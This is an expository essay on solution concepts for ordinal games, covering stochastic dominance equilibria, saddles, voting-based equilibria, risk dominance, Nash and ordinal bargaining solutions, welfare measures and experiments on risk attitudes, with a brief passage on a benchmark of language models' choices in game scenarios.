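One gamble first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it offers at least as high a chance of doing that well or better, and for some outcome a higher chance. The dominating gamble gives a player higher expected utility under every utility function consistent with her ranking of outcomes, so she can reject the dominated one without knowing her utilities. In *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (2024), Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues trace ordinal games back at least to Peter Fishburn's *Non-cooperative stochastic dominance games* (1978).

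In *Stochastic dominance equilibria in two-person noncooperative games*, Perea, Peters and colleagues (2006) call a mixed strategy a best reply if no other strategy leads to a gamble that dominates the one it produces. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. They also study higher degrees of dominance, which rank more gambles. For sums of money, second-degree dominance ranks one gamble above another when all risk-averse people agree on that ranking, but a ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine who is risk-averse.

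With first-order dominance, an equilibrium always exists. We can pick any compatible utility functions and take a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. No other strategy dominates either player's equilibrium strategy, because a dominating strategy would have higher expected utility. Conversely, in a finite game every undominated strategy maximises expected utility for some compatible utility function. The equilibria are therefore exactly the mixed profiles that are Nash equilibria under some compatible utilities.

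In the cyclic game, when Column mixes between L and R, T gives Row some chance of her best outcome and some chance of her worst, while B gives her no chance of either. So none of Row's strategies, pure or mixed, stochastically dominates another. The same is true for Column when Row mixes, so the equilibria are exactly the profiles in which both players mix.

Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, define a looser concept, ordinal-Nash, which they call "very permissive". It requires only that players never use a pure strategy when another pure strategy leads to a dominating gamble. Players still anticipate each other's mixed strategies correctly, but they need not maximise expected utility under any utility function. Suppose ten columns are equally likely. Strategy a gives a good outcome in three of them, a middling one in four and a bad one in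 three. Strategy b always gives the middling outcome, and c gives the good one in six columns and the bad one in four. Neither b nor c dominates a. But a coin toss between b and c dominates a, because it gives the good outcome equally often (30% of the time) and the bad one less often (20% rather than 30%). At least one of b and c is therefore better than a under every utility function compatible with the ranking, yet ordinal-Nash allows a.

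The concept can still be informative. In rock-paper-scissors, where players prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing, the only ordinal-Nash profile is for both to play each move a third of the time. Suppose Ann's moves are not equally likely, and rock is at least as likely as each of the others. Paper then dominates scissors for Bob, because it wins at least as often, loses no more often, and does strictly better on at least one of the two. So Bob never plays scissors. Ann's rock then never wins and her paper never loses, so paper dominates rock and she shouldn't play rock, which contradicts the assumption that it is her most likely move. The same argument works if her most likely move is paper or scissors. Since every Nash equilibrium is also an ordinal-Nash profile, the equilibrium of this game doesn't depend on how much a draw is worth.

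### Playing several games at once

A solution concept permits bracketing, in Sandomirskiy and colleagues' terms, if players who are in two unrelated games at the same time may treat each one separately. Ordinal-Nash does not. Suppose Row and Column play two copies of the cyclic game at once and add up their payoffs. Column plays L with probability 1/4 in the first copy and 3/4 in the second, and both players mix independently in each copy. Each copy on its own is an ordinal-Nash profile. But Row sometimes plays T in the first copy and B in the second, when the reverse would be better:

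| Row's choices | Total of 3 | Total of 4 | Total of 6 | Total of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, then B | 9/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| B, then T | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 9/16 |

Adding payoffs requires more than a ranking of each game's outcomes. Sandomirskiy and colleagues derive a scale for adding them from how players rank combinations of outcomes from separate games. They consider solution concepts that permit bracketing (treating separate games independently), treat all players alike, and never have a player choose a stochastically dominated strategy more often than the one that dominates it. They prove that under any such concept, players evaluate every gamble by a single number, calculated the same way in every game. Players either choose only strategies with the highest number or choose strategies with higher numbers more often.

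That number is a weighted average of terms of the form

K_a(X) = (1/a)·log E[exp(aX)],

where X is the gamble, E is the expected value, and a positive a means a liking for risk. At a = 0, the term is the expected payoff. If players maximise a single K_a, the equilibrium of the cyclic game is one that we have already calculated, in which L has probability 1/(1 + e^a). The theorem allows any a, but players can't use one value in one game and a different value in the next. The scale itself enters when we add payoffs, but the consistent attitude to risk is a consequence of the axioms.

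### Sets of strategies instead of probabilities

Another approach avoids gambles by predicting a set of strategies for each player. Duggan and Le Breton (2014), in *Choice-theoretic Solutions for Strategic Form Games*, study sets that are in equilibrium with each other. In what they call a Shapley solution, each player's set contains exactly the strategies that no pure strategy strictly dominates when the others stay within their sets. A smallest such solution is a saddle, which Lloyd Shapley introduced for two-player zero-sum games. Shapley proved in 1964 that each of these games has only one saddle, and Duggan and Le Breton extend this to a wider class that includes every game with a unique mixed equilibrium.

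The only Shapley solution of the cyclic game contains all four strategies. If Column's set were just L, Row's would be just T, but then Column's would have to be R. If Column's set were just R, Row's would be just B, but then Column's would have to be L. The solution again excludes no outcome, but this time it assigns no probabilities.

Saddles are more useful in larger games, where they can locate an equilibrium before anyone has measured the players' utilities. For any utilities compatible with the players' rankings, every Shapley solution contains all the strategies used in at least one Nash equilibrium. Any mixed equilibrium of the smaller game, in which each player is restricted to their set in the solution, is also an equilibrium of the full game. This is because for each strategy outside a player's set, some strategy inside it is strictly better as long as the others stay within theirs,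 so no player gains by leaving.

With weak dominance, there may be no solution. In Hillas and Samet's two-by-two game, ruling out B rules out R, but without R there is no reason to rule out B. Duggan and Le Breton give an example with the same pattern and show that a solution does exist with Börgers dominance. For any compatible utilities, every mixed equilibrium uses only strategies from some Börgers solution.

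One can instead require only that some strategy inside a player's set weakly dominates each strategy outside it. The players' full strategy sets meet this condition, so there is always a smallest collection of sets that meets it, called a weak saddle. *An Ordinal Minimax Theorem* (2014) notes that finding a weak saddle is NP-hard in two-player games that aren't zero-sum. No known method is therefore fast for all large games of this kind.

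### Second-best replies and threats

Cruz and Simaan kept to pure strategies in *Ordinal games and generalized Nash and Stackelberg solutions* (2000) but relaxed the requirement that everyone play a best reply. Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues explain in *Nash without Numbers* (2026) that in an {m, n} solution, one player chooses her mth-best reply and the other his nth-best. A {1, 1} solution is a pure Nash equilibrium. The cyclic game has none, but (T, L) and (B, R) are {1, 2} solutions, and (T, R) and (B, L) are {2, 1} solutions. Every cell therefore qualifies, although in each one a player knowingly passes up a better reply. Collevecchio and colleagues report that Pradelski and Tarbush proved in 2024 that almost every game has a profile in which all players but one choose a best reply and the remaining player chooses a best or second-best one.

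*The Complexity of Computing Robust Mediated Equilibria in Ordinal Games* (Conitzer, 2024) uses threats, an idea from the folk theorems for repeated games, in which players keep to a plan because the others would punish anyone who departed from it. A mediated equilibrium consists of a joint plan, which may be random, and a punishment for each player. It is robust if, under every utility function compatible with the players' rankings, no player would prefer to abandon the plan and reply as well as she can to her punishment. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players can plan to cooperate and threaten to defect. Each prefers mutual cooperation to the outcome of her best reply to defection, so the rankings alone are enough to show that this equilibrium is robust.

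The cyclic game has no robust mediated equilibrium. B guarantees Row at least 2 under any punishment, so if she dislikes getting 1 enough, she rejects any plan that might lead to (T, R). L guarantees Column at least 2, which rules out (B, R) in the same way. The plan can therefore use only (T, L) and (B, L), neither of which gives Column 4. If Row's punishment included any chance of T, a sufficiently risk-loving Column would reject the plan and play R in the hope of getting 4. Row must therefore threaten to play B for certain. Column could then get 3 by playing L, so the plan must always give him 3, which means it must always choose (B, L). But Row gets only 2 from (B, L), and she can do better by rejecting the plan, whatever the punishment. If Column punishes her by playing L for certain, T gives her 4, and otherwise B gives her at least 2 and sometimes 3.

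### Choosing a reply by vote

Gemp and colleagues define an equilibrium with ordinary probabilities and a separate mixed strategy for each player, using only how a player ranks her own strategies within each column. They treat each ranking as a ballot, weight it by the probability of its column, and use a voting rule to pick the best reply. A profile is an equilibrium if every player's mixed strategy is a winner under her voting rule.

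Their main example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays the three moves with probabilities of 25%, 30% and 45%. If these are for rock, paper and scissors in that order, the ballots are:

| Opponent's move | Weight | Player's ranking of her own moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | paper, rock, scissors |
| Paper | 30% | scissors, paper, rock |
| Scissors | 45% | rock, scissors, paper |

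The Borda rule gives two points for first place on a ballot, one for second and none for third. Rock scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.15, scissors scores 1.05 and paper 0.80, so rock is the best reply.

By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, an equilibrium exists if each player's set of winning mixtures is never empty, is convex and meets a continuity condition. The continuity condition is that if the opponents' probabilities approach a limit, and the winning mixtures along the way approach a limit too, the limiting mixture must win at the limiting probabilities. When two strategies tie, for example, the rule has to accept both and every mixture of the two. Borda meets these conditions, as do several rules that don't score ranks. For rules that fail the conditions, Gemp and colleagues define a smoothed best reply, which averages the results of many votes after randomly replacing some ballots and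 slightly disturbing the weights.

In the cyclic game, each player has only two strategies, so voting reduces to majority rule. Row chooses T if the probability of L is above 1/2 and B if it is below 1/2, and she is willing to mix only if it is exactly 1/2. Similarly, Column is willing to mix only if Row plays T with probability 1/2. Voting therefore gives a single equilibrium, in which both players choose each strategy half the time, whereas stochastic dominance and saddles rule out almost nothing.

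Gemp and colleagues use the method to evaluate computer programs that play Atari games. One player chooses a program, and the other, who wants it to do badly, chooses the game to test it on. Scores on different Atari games are hard to compare, so each program gets one of four grades on each game, based on which quarter of the programs it falls into. A program called Rainbow comes out strongest even though an adversary picks the games. Earlier work had ranked it first under nine voting rules, but only with equal weight on every game. The grades do require comparing columns, since a top-quarter result on one game counts the same as a top-quarter result on another.

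The second application uses data from 115 online elections in which groups of four chose a leader. Each participant stated a willingness to lead, from 0 to 10, and ranked the other three. The two most willing faced each other in a runoff, decided by the rankings of the other two. With 11 levels of willingness and six possible rankings, each participant had 66 strategies. Participants also reported whom they wanted to win. In about 30% of the elections, everyone's choice was a best reply to the others' choices, under a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the rest, at least one person could have done better. One participant, for instance, stated a high willingness and won, despite being only their own third choice. If they had stated a lower willingness, the runoff would have been between their first and second choices.

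Participants had to choose without seeing each other's choices, and the instructions told them that ranking the others truthfully was in their interest, so these results don't show that 70% of the groups reasoned badly.

### Does voting bring in a utility scale?

One objection is that Borda turns ranks into numbers and averages them, as expected utility does. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge this. If we write each strategy's Borda score into the table as a payoff, a Borda equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. Using Borda therefore means assuming that every step down a ranking is an equal loss, in every column.

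Under this assumption, adding a strategy that nobody would ever use can change the equilibrium, which can't happen with fixed cardinal payoffs. Suppose Row has a third strategy, D, which is worse than B in both columns. It ranks last against L, and between B and T against R. If q is the probability of L, T now scores 2q, while B scores q + 2(1 − q). These are equal when q = 2/3, so Column has to play L two-thirds of the time instead of half the time.

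Maximal lotteries avoid this problem because they use only pairwise comparisons. A maximal lottery is a mixture of strategies such that, against any given strategy, the one drawn from the mixture ranks higher at least as often as it ranks lower. With D available, Row is still willing to mix T and B only when L has probability 1/2, and she never uses D.

But pairwise majorities can form a cycle. Against the opponent in the rock-paper-scissors example, paper ranks above rock 55% of the time, rock above scissors 70% of the time, and scissors above paper 75% of the time. The maximal lottery is 50% rock, 40% paper and 10% scissors. This mixture wins as often as it loses, whereas rock alone wins 45% of the time and loses 30%. It also puts 40% of its weight on paper, which wins only 25% of the time and loses 45%.

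If a win is equally good whichever move it beats, rock stochastically dominates paper here. Gemp and colleagues point out that neither Borda nor maximal lotteries select a stochastically dominated strategy, but their definition of dominance allows a win to be worth far more in one column than in another. The maximal lottery goes wrong because rankings within columns omit the player's knowledge that a win is equally good in every column.

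Both rules also ignore how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another. In the cyclic game, they treat Row's preference for T against L and her preference for B against R as equally strong. Suppose that T and B are worth 1 and 0 to her against L, but 0.49 and 0.51 against R. If L has a probability of 49%, the vote picks B, which has an expected payoff of 0.26, although T would give her 0.74.

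Gemp and colleagues prove limits on such losses, but the bounds are loose, as one would expect when the true utilities could be almost anything. One bound covers two-player games in which each player's payoffs are non-negative and add up to 1 in every column, so no payoff is above 1. In these games, some voting rule leads a standard learning process to a profile from which neither player can gain more than 0.75 by switching.

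### Conitzer's conjecture

According to Gemp and colleagues, Conitzer conjectured that defining mixed Nash equilibrium for ordinal games "cannot be done without access to cardinal utilities". They respond with a definition that needs only rankings and probabilities, and call it the first of its kind. Perea and colleagues, whom they don't cite, defined a mixed equilibrium for ordinal preferences two decades earlier, although it rules out very little in the cyclic game. The conjecture is false if it means that rankings can't define any mixed equilibrium.

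Conitzer's own solution must remain an equilibrium whatever the players' true utilities are, which voting doesn't guarantee. Gemp and colleagues describe their equilibrium as robust because changing the utilities without changing the rankings never affects it, but the players may still have a reason to deviate. In the cyclic game, compatible utility functions can put the equilibrium probabilities anywhere between 0 and 1. The half-and-half profile is a Nash equilibrium only if each player gains as much by choosing the better reply to one of the opponent's strategies as to the other. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have a mixed equilibrium that holds for every compatible utility function, but the cyclic game has none.

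## Risk dominance, bargaining and welfare measures

Stochastic dominance and voting do not require payoff sizes, but risk dominance, Nash's bargaining solution and measures of social welfare use them to choose among outcomes when rankings alone do not determine the choice.

### Risk dominance

Two hunters choose separately whether to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets a payoff of 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets h whatever the other does.

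| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, h |
| Hare | h, 0 | h, h |

The hunters' rankings of the cells are the same for every h between 0 and 4. There are two pure equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and both hunters prefer the first. But a hunter who isn't sure what the other will do may sensibly choose hare. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in 1988 to take this into account. In a symmetric game with two strategies, a pure equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either one. Against such an opponent, stag gives an expected payoff of 2 and hare gives h. The stag equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant if h is below 2, and the hare equilibrium if h is above 2.

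If hare pays the two hunters different amounts, h₁ and h₂, Harsanyi and Selten multiply what each hunter would lose by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium. The product is (4 − h₁)(4 − h₂) for stag and h₁h₂ for hare, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. With h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3.5, the products are 1.5 and 3.5, so hare is risk-dominant even though the first hunter would lose only 1 by hunting stag alone. Multiplying all of one hunter's payoffs by 10 multiplies both products by 10 and leaves their order unchanged, so the criterion doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's.

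A well-known argument for risk dominance, due to Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1993), supposes that h could be any number, even below 0 or above 4, and that each hunter observes it with a small error. A hunter whose reading is well above 4 chooses hare whatever the other does. One whose reading is near 4 thinks the other is about as likely to have a higher reading as a lower one, so she gives the other no more than about an even chance of choosing stag. Stag is then worth at most about 2 to her, and she chooses hare too. The same reasoning applies to slightly lower readings, and so on down to 2. A similar argument, starting from readings below 0, shows that hunters with readings below 2 choose stag.

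If the payoffs are sums of money, the value of h above which hare is risk-dominant depends on the hunters' attitude to risk. For hunters whose utility is the square root of the amount, an even chance of 4 or 0 has an expected utility of 1, so hare is risk-dominant when h is above 1. At h = 1.5, they would select hare, while risk-neutral hunters would select stag. *Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example in which one action pays 16 if the players match and 0 if they don't, while the other pays 8 if they match and 7 if they don't. If the other player is equally likely to choose either action, the first action has the higher average payoff, 8 compared with 7.5, but with square-root utility the second has the higher expected utility, about 2.74 compared with 2.

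Pease and Whitmeyer also identify when such a reversal is impossible. They call one action safer than another if a player who prefers it under any given belief still prefers it under that belief after becoming more risk-averse. When there are two columns and neither action dominates the other, an action is safer exactly when both its payoffs lie within the range of the other's. If the action in a risk-dominant equilibrium is safer, the equilibrium remains risk-dominant however much more risk-averse the players become. Hare always yields h, which lies between stag's payoffs of 0 and 4, so greater risk aversion can never overturn a selection of hare, but it can always overturn a selection of stag if it is strong enough.

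The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose one action pays 5 if the players match and 2 if they don't, and the other pays 4 and 1. Neither pair of payoffs lies within the range of the other. But the first action has both the higher best payoff and the higher worst payoff, so against an opponent equally likely to choose either action, it has the higher expected utility under every utility function that preserves the ranking. It is therefore risk-dominant under all of them. In symmetric two-by-two games, then, the utility scale matters for risk dominance only if one action's payoffs lie strictly between the other's.

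### Nash's bargaining solution

In 1950 John Nash had already used a product of this kind to say how two people should divide something between them. He described a bargaining problem by the pairs of utilities that the two could reach by agreement, and by the pair they would get if they failed to agree. His solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over disagreement. He proved that no other solution meets four conditions:

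- no other agreement is better for one person without being worse for the other;
- if the problem is symmetric, both people gain the same utility;
- a positive affine change of either person's utilities doesn't affect the agreement;
- removing agreements that they would not have chosen doesn't affect it either.

The third condition allows only affine changes, and other changes can move the solution. Suppose Ann and Bob must divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If both are risk-neutral and Ann gets x, the product is x(100 − x), which is largest at an even split. If Bob's utility is instead the square root of his share, the product is x√(100 − x), which is largest when Ann gets $66.67 and Bob $33.33. In general, if Bob's utility is his share raised to a positive power r, he always prefers more money to less, but the amount he gets is 100r/(1 + r) dollars, which is about $9 if r is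 0.1 and $66.67 if r is 2.

*An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (Zhang and Zhang, 2008) works through the last case and compares it with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each person the same fraction of the highest utility they could get. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Bob receives $61.80. If his utility is his share rather than its square, both solutions give an even split, so neither is ordinal.

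Bob's attitude to risk matters even though both people get a guaranteed sum. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* points out that two people who both want more cake have the same ordinal preferences. If only these preferences counted, the division could favour one person only if the two would fare differently without an agreement.

The main reply is that bargaining does involve risk, because the talks may fail. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, restate Nash's solution in these terms. A proposed agreement is Nash's solution if, whenever one person would accept some risk of a breakdown to get a different agreement, the other would accept the same risk to keep the proposed one.

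An even split fails this test if Ann is risk-neutral and Bob has square-root utility. Suppose Ann demands $60, at a 15% risk of breakdown. She prefers an 85% chance of $60 to $50 for certain. Bob gives in, because $40 for certain gives him a utility of about 6.3, while an 85% chance of $50 gives him an expected utility of about 6.0. If the proposal is instead $66.67 for Ann and she demands $70, she will accept a risk of up to 4.8%, but Bob will hold out at any risk up to 5.1%.

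Rubinstein and colleagues call this an ordinal version of Nash's solution because it refers to preferences instead of utility numbers, and de Clippel (2009) rephrases Nash's theory in the same way. But the preferences are over gambles, so a ranking of the agreements alone doesn't determine the solution.

The finding that risk aversion reduces a bargainer's share is one of the most frequently quoted in the field, according to Volij and Winter (2002). It relies on expected utility theory, where the curvature of a single utility function reflects both a person's dislike of risk and how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Volij and Winter apply Menahem Yaari's alternative theory, which separates the two, and find that risk aversion then has no effect unless the outcome involves lotteries. Osborne notes that risk aversion can even increase a bargainer's share if the agreements themselves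 are risky. A risk-averse person who might end up worse off with a deal than without one needs better terms to accept it.

The risk of breakdown makes Nash's solution more convincing as a prediction than as a standard of fairness. An arbitrator making a final division of an inheritance has no obvious reason to give less to the heir who is more afraid of ending up with nothing.

### Why two people need more than a ranking

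Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that no one can repair Nash's solution for two people by making it ordinal. Let x and y be Ann's and Bob's utilities, each equal to their share of the money, so that the efficient agreements satisfy x + y = 1 and disagreement gives (0, 0). Now replace x by x² and y by 2y − y². Both functions are strictly increasing from 0 to 1, so neither person's ranking changes, and 0 and 1 stay where they are. If x + y = 1, then

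x² + (2y − y²) = x² + 1 − (1 − y)² = x² + 1 − x² = 1.

The efficient agreements therefore form the same line as before, and the points below it still fill the same triangle. The problem is unchanged in terms of utilities, so a solution must select the same pair of utilities. But an ordinal solution must also select the same division of the money, so the two functions must leave its pair of utilities unchanged. Since x = x² only if x is 0 or 1, the only such points on the line are (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one person gets all the money.

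An even split, for example, becomes (1/4, 3/4) after the change. Selecting (1/2, 1/2) again would now give Ann about $70.71.

The argument covers every two-person problem with a continuous frontier along which one person's gain is the other's loss, because increasing transformations of the utilities can turn any such frontier into x + y = 1. Safra and Samet, in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, point out that the functions also leave (0, 0) and (1, 1) unchanged. At (0, 0) Ann and Bob don't agree, and at (1, 1) each gets everything, which is impossible.

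The proof assumes that a solution depends only on utilities. Dividing the money equally is efficient and doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk, but it violates this assumption because it uses the dollar amounts. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, extend this idea to choices that don't involve money. They measure an outcome's value to a person by the fraction of all possible outcomes that the person likes no better than it, and choose the outcome that maximises the smaller of the two people's fractions.

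Suppose two people have to choose a number from 0 to 1. One wants to be as close as possible to 0.1. The other likes 0.5 best, but minds a shortfall twice as much as an equal excess. Each of them finds 0.375 at least as good as 62.5% of the numbers, and for any other choice that share is lower for at least one of them. This compromise is closer to the second person's ideal than 0.3, the midpoint between the two ideals.

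Echenique and Núñez also describe a procedure that leads to the compromise. One person proposes a set of outcomes, and the other either picks one or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first must pick. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 100 dollars, and Ann offers every split that gives Bob at most m dollars. Bob can take m, or he can reply with every split that gives Ann at most m. She would then take m, leaving him 100 − m. He accepts her offer only if m is at least 50, so Ann sets m at 50.

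The result depends on how we measure sets of outcomes. If we gave half of the weight to splits where Ann gets less than $20, the compromise would be $20 for Ann and $80 for Bob. Echenique and Núñez prove that a suitable measure can select any efficient outcome that is neither person's favourite. The choice of measure therefore affects the result much as the choice of utility scale does in Nash's solution, but the measure is the same for both people and doesn't depend on how either feels about risk.

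### Ordinal solutions for three or more people

With three people, an efficient and symmetric solution can depend on rankings alone. Researchers usually credit it to Shapley and Martin Shubik, who documented it in 1982. Suppose agreements are efficient when x + y + z = 1, and disagreement gives everyone 0. We look for a point where any two people's payoffs, together with the third person's disagreement payoff, make an efficient agreement. Each pair's payoffs must then add up to 1, so the point is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). That point isn't feasible, so we repeat the step with 1/2 in place of the disagreement payoff, which gives 1/4 each. The next steps give 3/8 and 5/16, and the sequence converges to 1/3 each.

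Each step depends only on which combinations of payoffs are efficient. An increasing change of anyone's utilities changes the numbers assigned to outcomes but not which outcomes are efficient, so every point in the sequence, and the limit, still represents the same shares. Three people dividing a sum of money, who each want more of it, therefore each get a third, whatever their attitudes to risk. Under Nash's solution, by contrast, if two of them are risk-neutral and the third has square-root utility, they get $40, $40 and $20 out of $100.

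With two people, the same construction does not converge. Each person's new payoff must be efficient when paired with the other's old payoff, so payoffs of 0 lead to payoffs of 1, which lead back to 0.

Vidal-Puga (2015), in *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule*, describes negotiations whose outcomes approach this solution without lotteries. Two people bargain over a provisional agreement, and the third can then make one of them a counter-offer. Whoever is left out can usually ask for another round, up to a fixed limit. In the example above, one round leads to shares of 1/2, 0 and 1/2, two rounds to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and three to 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. The shares approach a third each as the number of rounds grows.

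Nash required that removing an agreement nobody would have chosen leave the result unchanged. The Shapley-Shubik solution doesn't meet this condition, because the removed agreement may have been one of the reference points in the sequence. Kıbrıs (2004) notes in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments* that no ordinal solution meets this condition and is also efficient and symmetric. But if the condition applies only when all the reference points remain available, the Shapley-Shubik solution is the only ordinal one that meets all three requirements.

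With four or more people, several points may satisfy the requirement at each step. Safra and Samet give each person their lowest payoff among these points if the current point is below the frontier, and their highest if it is above. Increasing changes of utility preserve minima and maxima, so the solution is still ordinal. *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players* (Samet and Safra, 2005) constructs a continuum of other ordinal solutions that are efficient and symmetric. Shapley's result rules out an acceptable ordinal solution for two people, but larger groups have many, and choosing among them requires a further principle.

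### Adding up payoffs

Cardinal payoffs are enough for Nash's product, but not for a sum of different people's payoffs. Each player's utilities are unique only up to a positive affine change, and we can choose that change separately for each player. Consider this prisoner's dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff, 6, while the only equilibrium has a total of 4. The price of anarchy, a common measure of what is lost when people act separately, is the best possible welfare divided by welfare in the worst equilibrium, so here it is 6/4, or 1.5. Multiplying all of Row's payoffs by 3 changes neither her preferences over gambles nor the equilibrium, but the equilibrium total becomes 8. The highest total becomes 13, and it occurs when Row defects and Column cooperates, no longer when both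 cooperate. The price of anarchy therefore rises to 13/8.

*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives an example with the same ratios. It proposes multiplying the players' gains over a fixed baseline, such as getting no resources, instead of adding them. With a baseline of 0, the ratio is 9/4 before Row's payoffs triple and 27/12 = 9/4 afterwards. The paper also derives upper bounds on the new measure for some classes of games.

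The new measure isn't ordinal, because raising both payoffs for mutual cooperation from 3 to 3.5 keeps the ranking but increases the ratio from 2.25 to about 3.06. The ratio also depends on the fallback. With the original payoffs, it would be about 2.78 if the fallback were worth 0.5 to each player instead of 0. Shilov and colleagues stress that we can't use any such measure to tell how much people really lose by acting separately unless we can compare utilities between people. If the payoffs are sums of money and we count everyone's dollar equally, we have made that comparison, and adding the payoffs is legitimate.

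One can also rescale the payoffs before adding them. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, gives each person a utility of 0 for disagreement and 1 for their best agreement, and chooses the agreement that maximises the total. The outcome then doesn't depend on the original units, but it still depends on attitudes to risk. When Ann and Bob divide $100 and Bob has square-root utility, he gets $25, even less than under Nash's solution. The weight given to a person's gains also depends on how good their best agreement is.

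Peitler objects to Nash's product because it can favour randomising for its own sake. If an arbitrator has one indivisible object to give to one of two people, the product is 0 whoever gets it, but 1/4 if a coin toss decides. Nobody who maximises expected utility can prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. The rescaled total is 1 in all three cases. Many people think the toss is fairer, which Peitler attributes partly to other benefits, such as the value people place on an open procedure.

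Payoff sizes also affect tests of how well AI systems serve the common good. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six simple games. The models failed to choose the action with the highest total payoff 39% of the time. Because a language model had generated the payoffs, Cobben and colleagues redrew them 1,000 times, keeping their order. The outcome with the highest total changed only in Chicken, where each player would most like to stand firm while the other gives way, and both standing firm is worst. It changed in 67% of the redraws of that game, because both players giving way often had almost the same total as only one giving way. The models' scores fell by 8 points on average, but no model moved more than two places in the ranking. However, the redraws changed both players' payoffs in the same way, and in the prisoner's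 dilemma they kept mutual cooperation's total the highest. The order of the payoffs alone doesn't guarantee that. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator in the table above were 10 instead of 4, the total would be highest when only one player defected.

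## What experiments show about payoff sizes and risk attitudes

An experimenter can control how much money is at stake in a game, but not how much utility participants get from it. Suppose the betting game pays $20 for a winning bet, nothing for a losing one and $8 for playing safe. For a risk-neutral Row, this is the game with γ = 0.8, where a coin toss between the bets strictly dominates B. If her utility is the square root of the amount, the game is equivalent to the one with γ at about 1.26, where nothing dominates B. We therefore can't tell from the choice alone whether a participant who plays safe is making a mistake or is just cautious.

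Predictions based on pure dominance are easier to test because they hold for every increasing utility for money. But Metzger and Rieger (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies*, show that even these predictions depend on how players weight probabilities. In cumulative prospect theory, an alternative to expected utility, the weight a player gives to a column depends on how its payoff ranks among the strategy's other payoffs. A column's weight can therefore differ between strategies, so a player may prefer a strategy that pays less in every column.

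### Paying people in lottery tickets

Experimenters can avoid guessing people's utility for money by paying them in chances of winning a fixed prize. Cedric Smith proposed the idea in 1961, and Roth and Malouf (1979) introduced this binary-lottery procedure to game experiments in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*. In the betting game, a winning bet could pay 100 tickets, a losing bet none and the safe strategy 40, with each ticket giving a 1% chance of $20. If we set the utility of $20 at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0, forty tickets have an expected utility of 0.4 however cautious the player is. A coin toss between the bets gives a 50% chance of the prize in either column, so it dominates the safe strategy for anyone who maximises expected utility and cares only about their own prize.

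Roth and Malouf used the procedure to test Nash's bargaining solution. Pairs of players had to agree on how to divide the tickets, which gave each player a chance to win their own prize. Nash's solution predicts an equal division whatever the prizes are. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, report that players who knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost equally, even when one prize was $1.25 and the other $3.75. When both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got a share that averaged 35 percentage points more than the other player's. A gap of 50 points would have equalised their expected winnings.

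Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, suggest that knowing the prizes changes what players expect each other to accept. If so, neither ordinal nor cardinal payoffs are enough to predict the agreement. Alternatively, players may care about what the other player earns. Each player then has four possible outcomes instead of two, and the tickets no longer fix the utility scale.

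The procedure does not always work in simpler tasks either. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999), in *Money does not induce risk neutral behavior*, paid one group in money and another in tickets for choosing between lotteries and valuing them. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality than the group paid in money, although the procedure is meant to make people maximise their expected number of tickets. But Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, found that tickets moved choices significantly towards risk neutrality.

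Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, gave 119 people two standard tests of risk attitude, with payoffs in lottery tickets. The ticket-maximising choice was made by 34% in one test and 17% in the other, and 11 people made it in both. In the second test, the choices did not differ significantly from those of 947 people who played for money in earlier studies at the same laboratory. The published version, by Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), also finds that fewer than half of the participants behave as if they were risk-neutral.

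These failures are evidence against expected utility as a description of behaviour, because anyone who maximises expected utility would maximise tickets. They don't support a purely ordinal reading of payoffs. Since paying in tickets doesn't reliably remove risk attitudes, experimenters have to measure them.

### Matching pennies with unequal payoffs

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, estimated risk attitudes from play in games where one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch. They begin with an experiment by Jack Ochs (1995):

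| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

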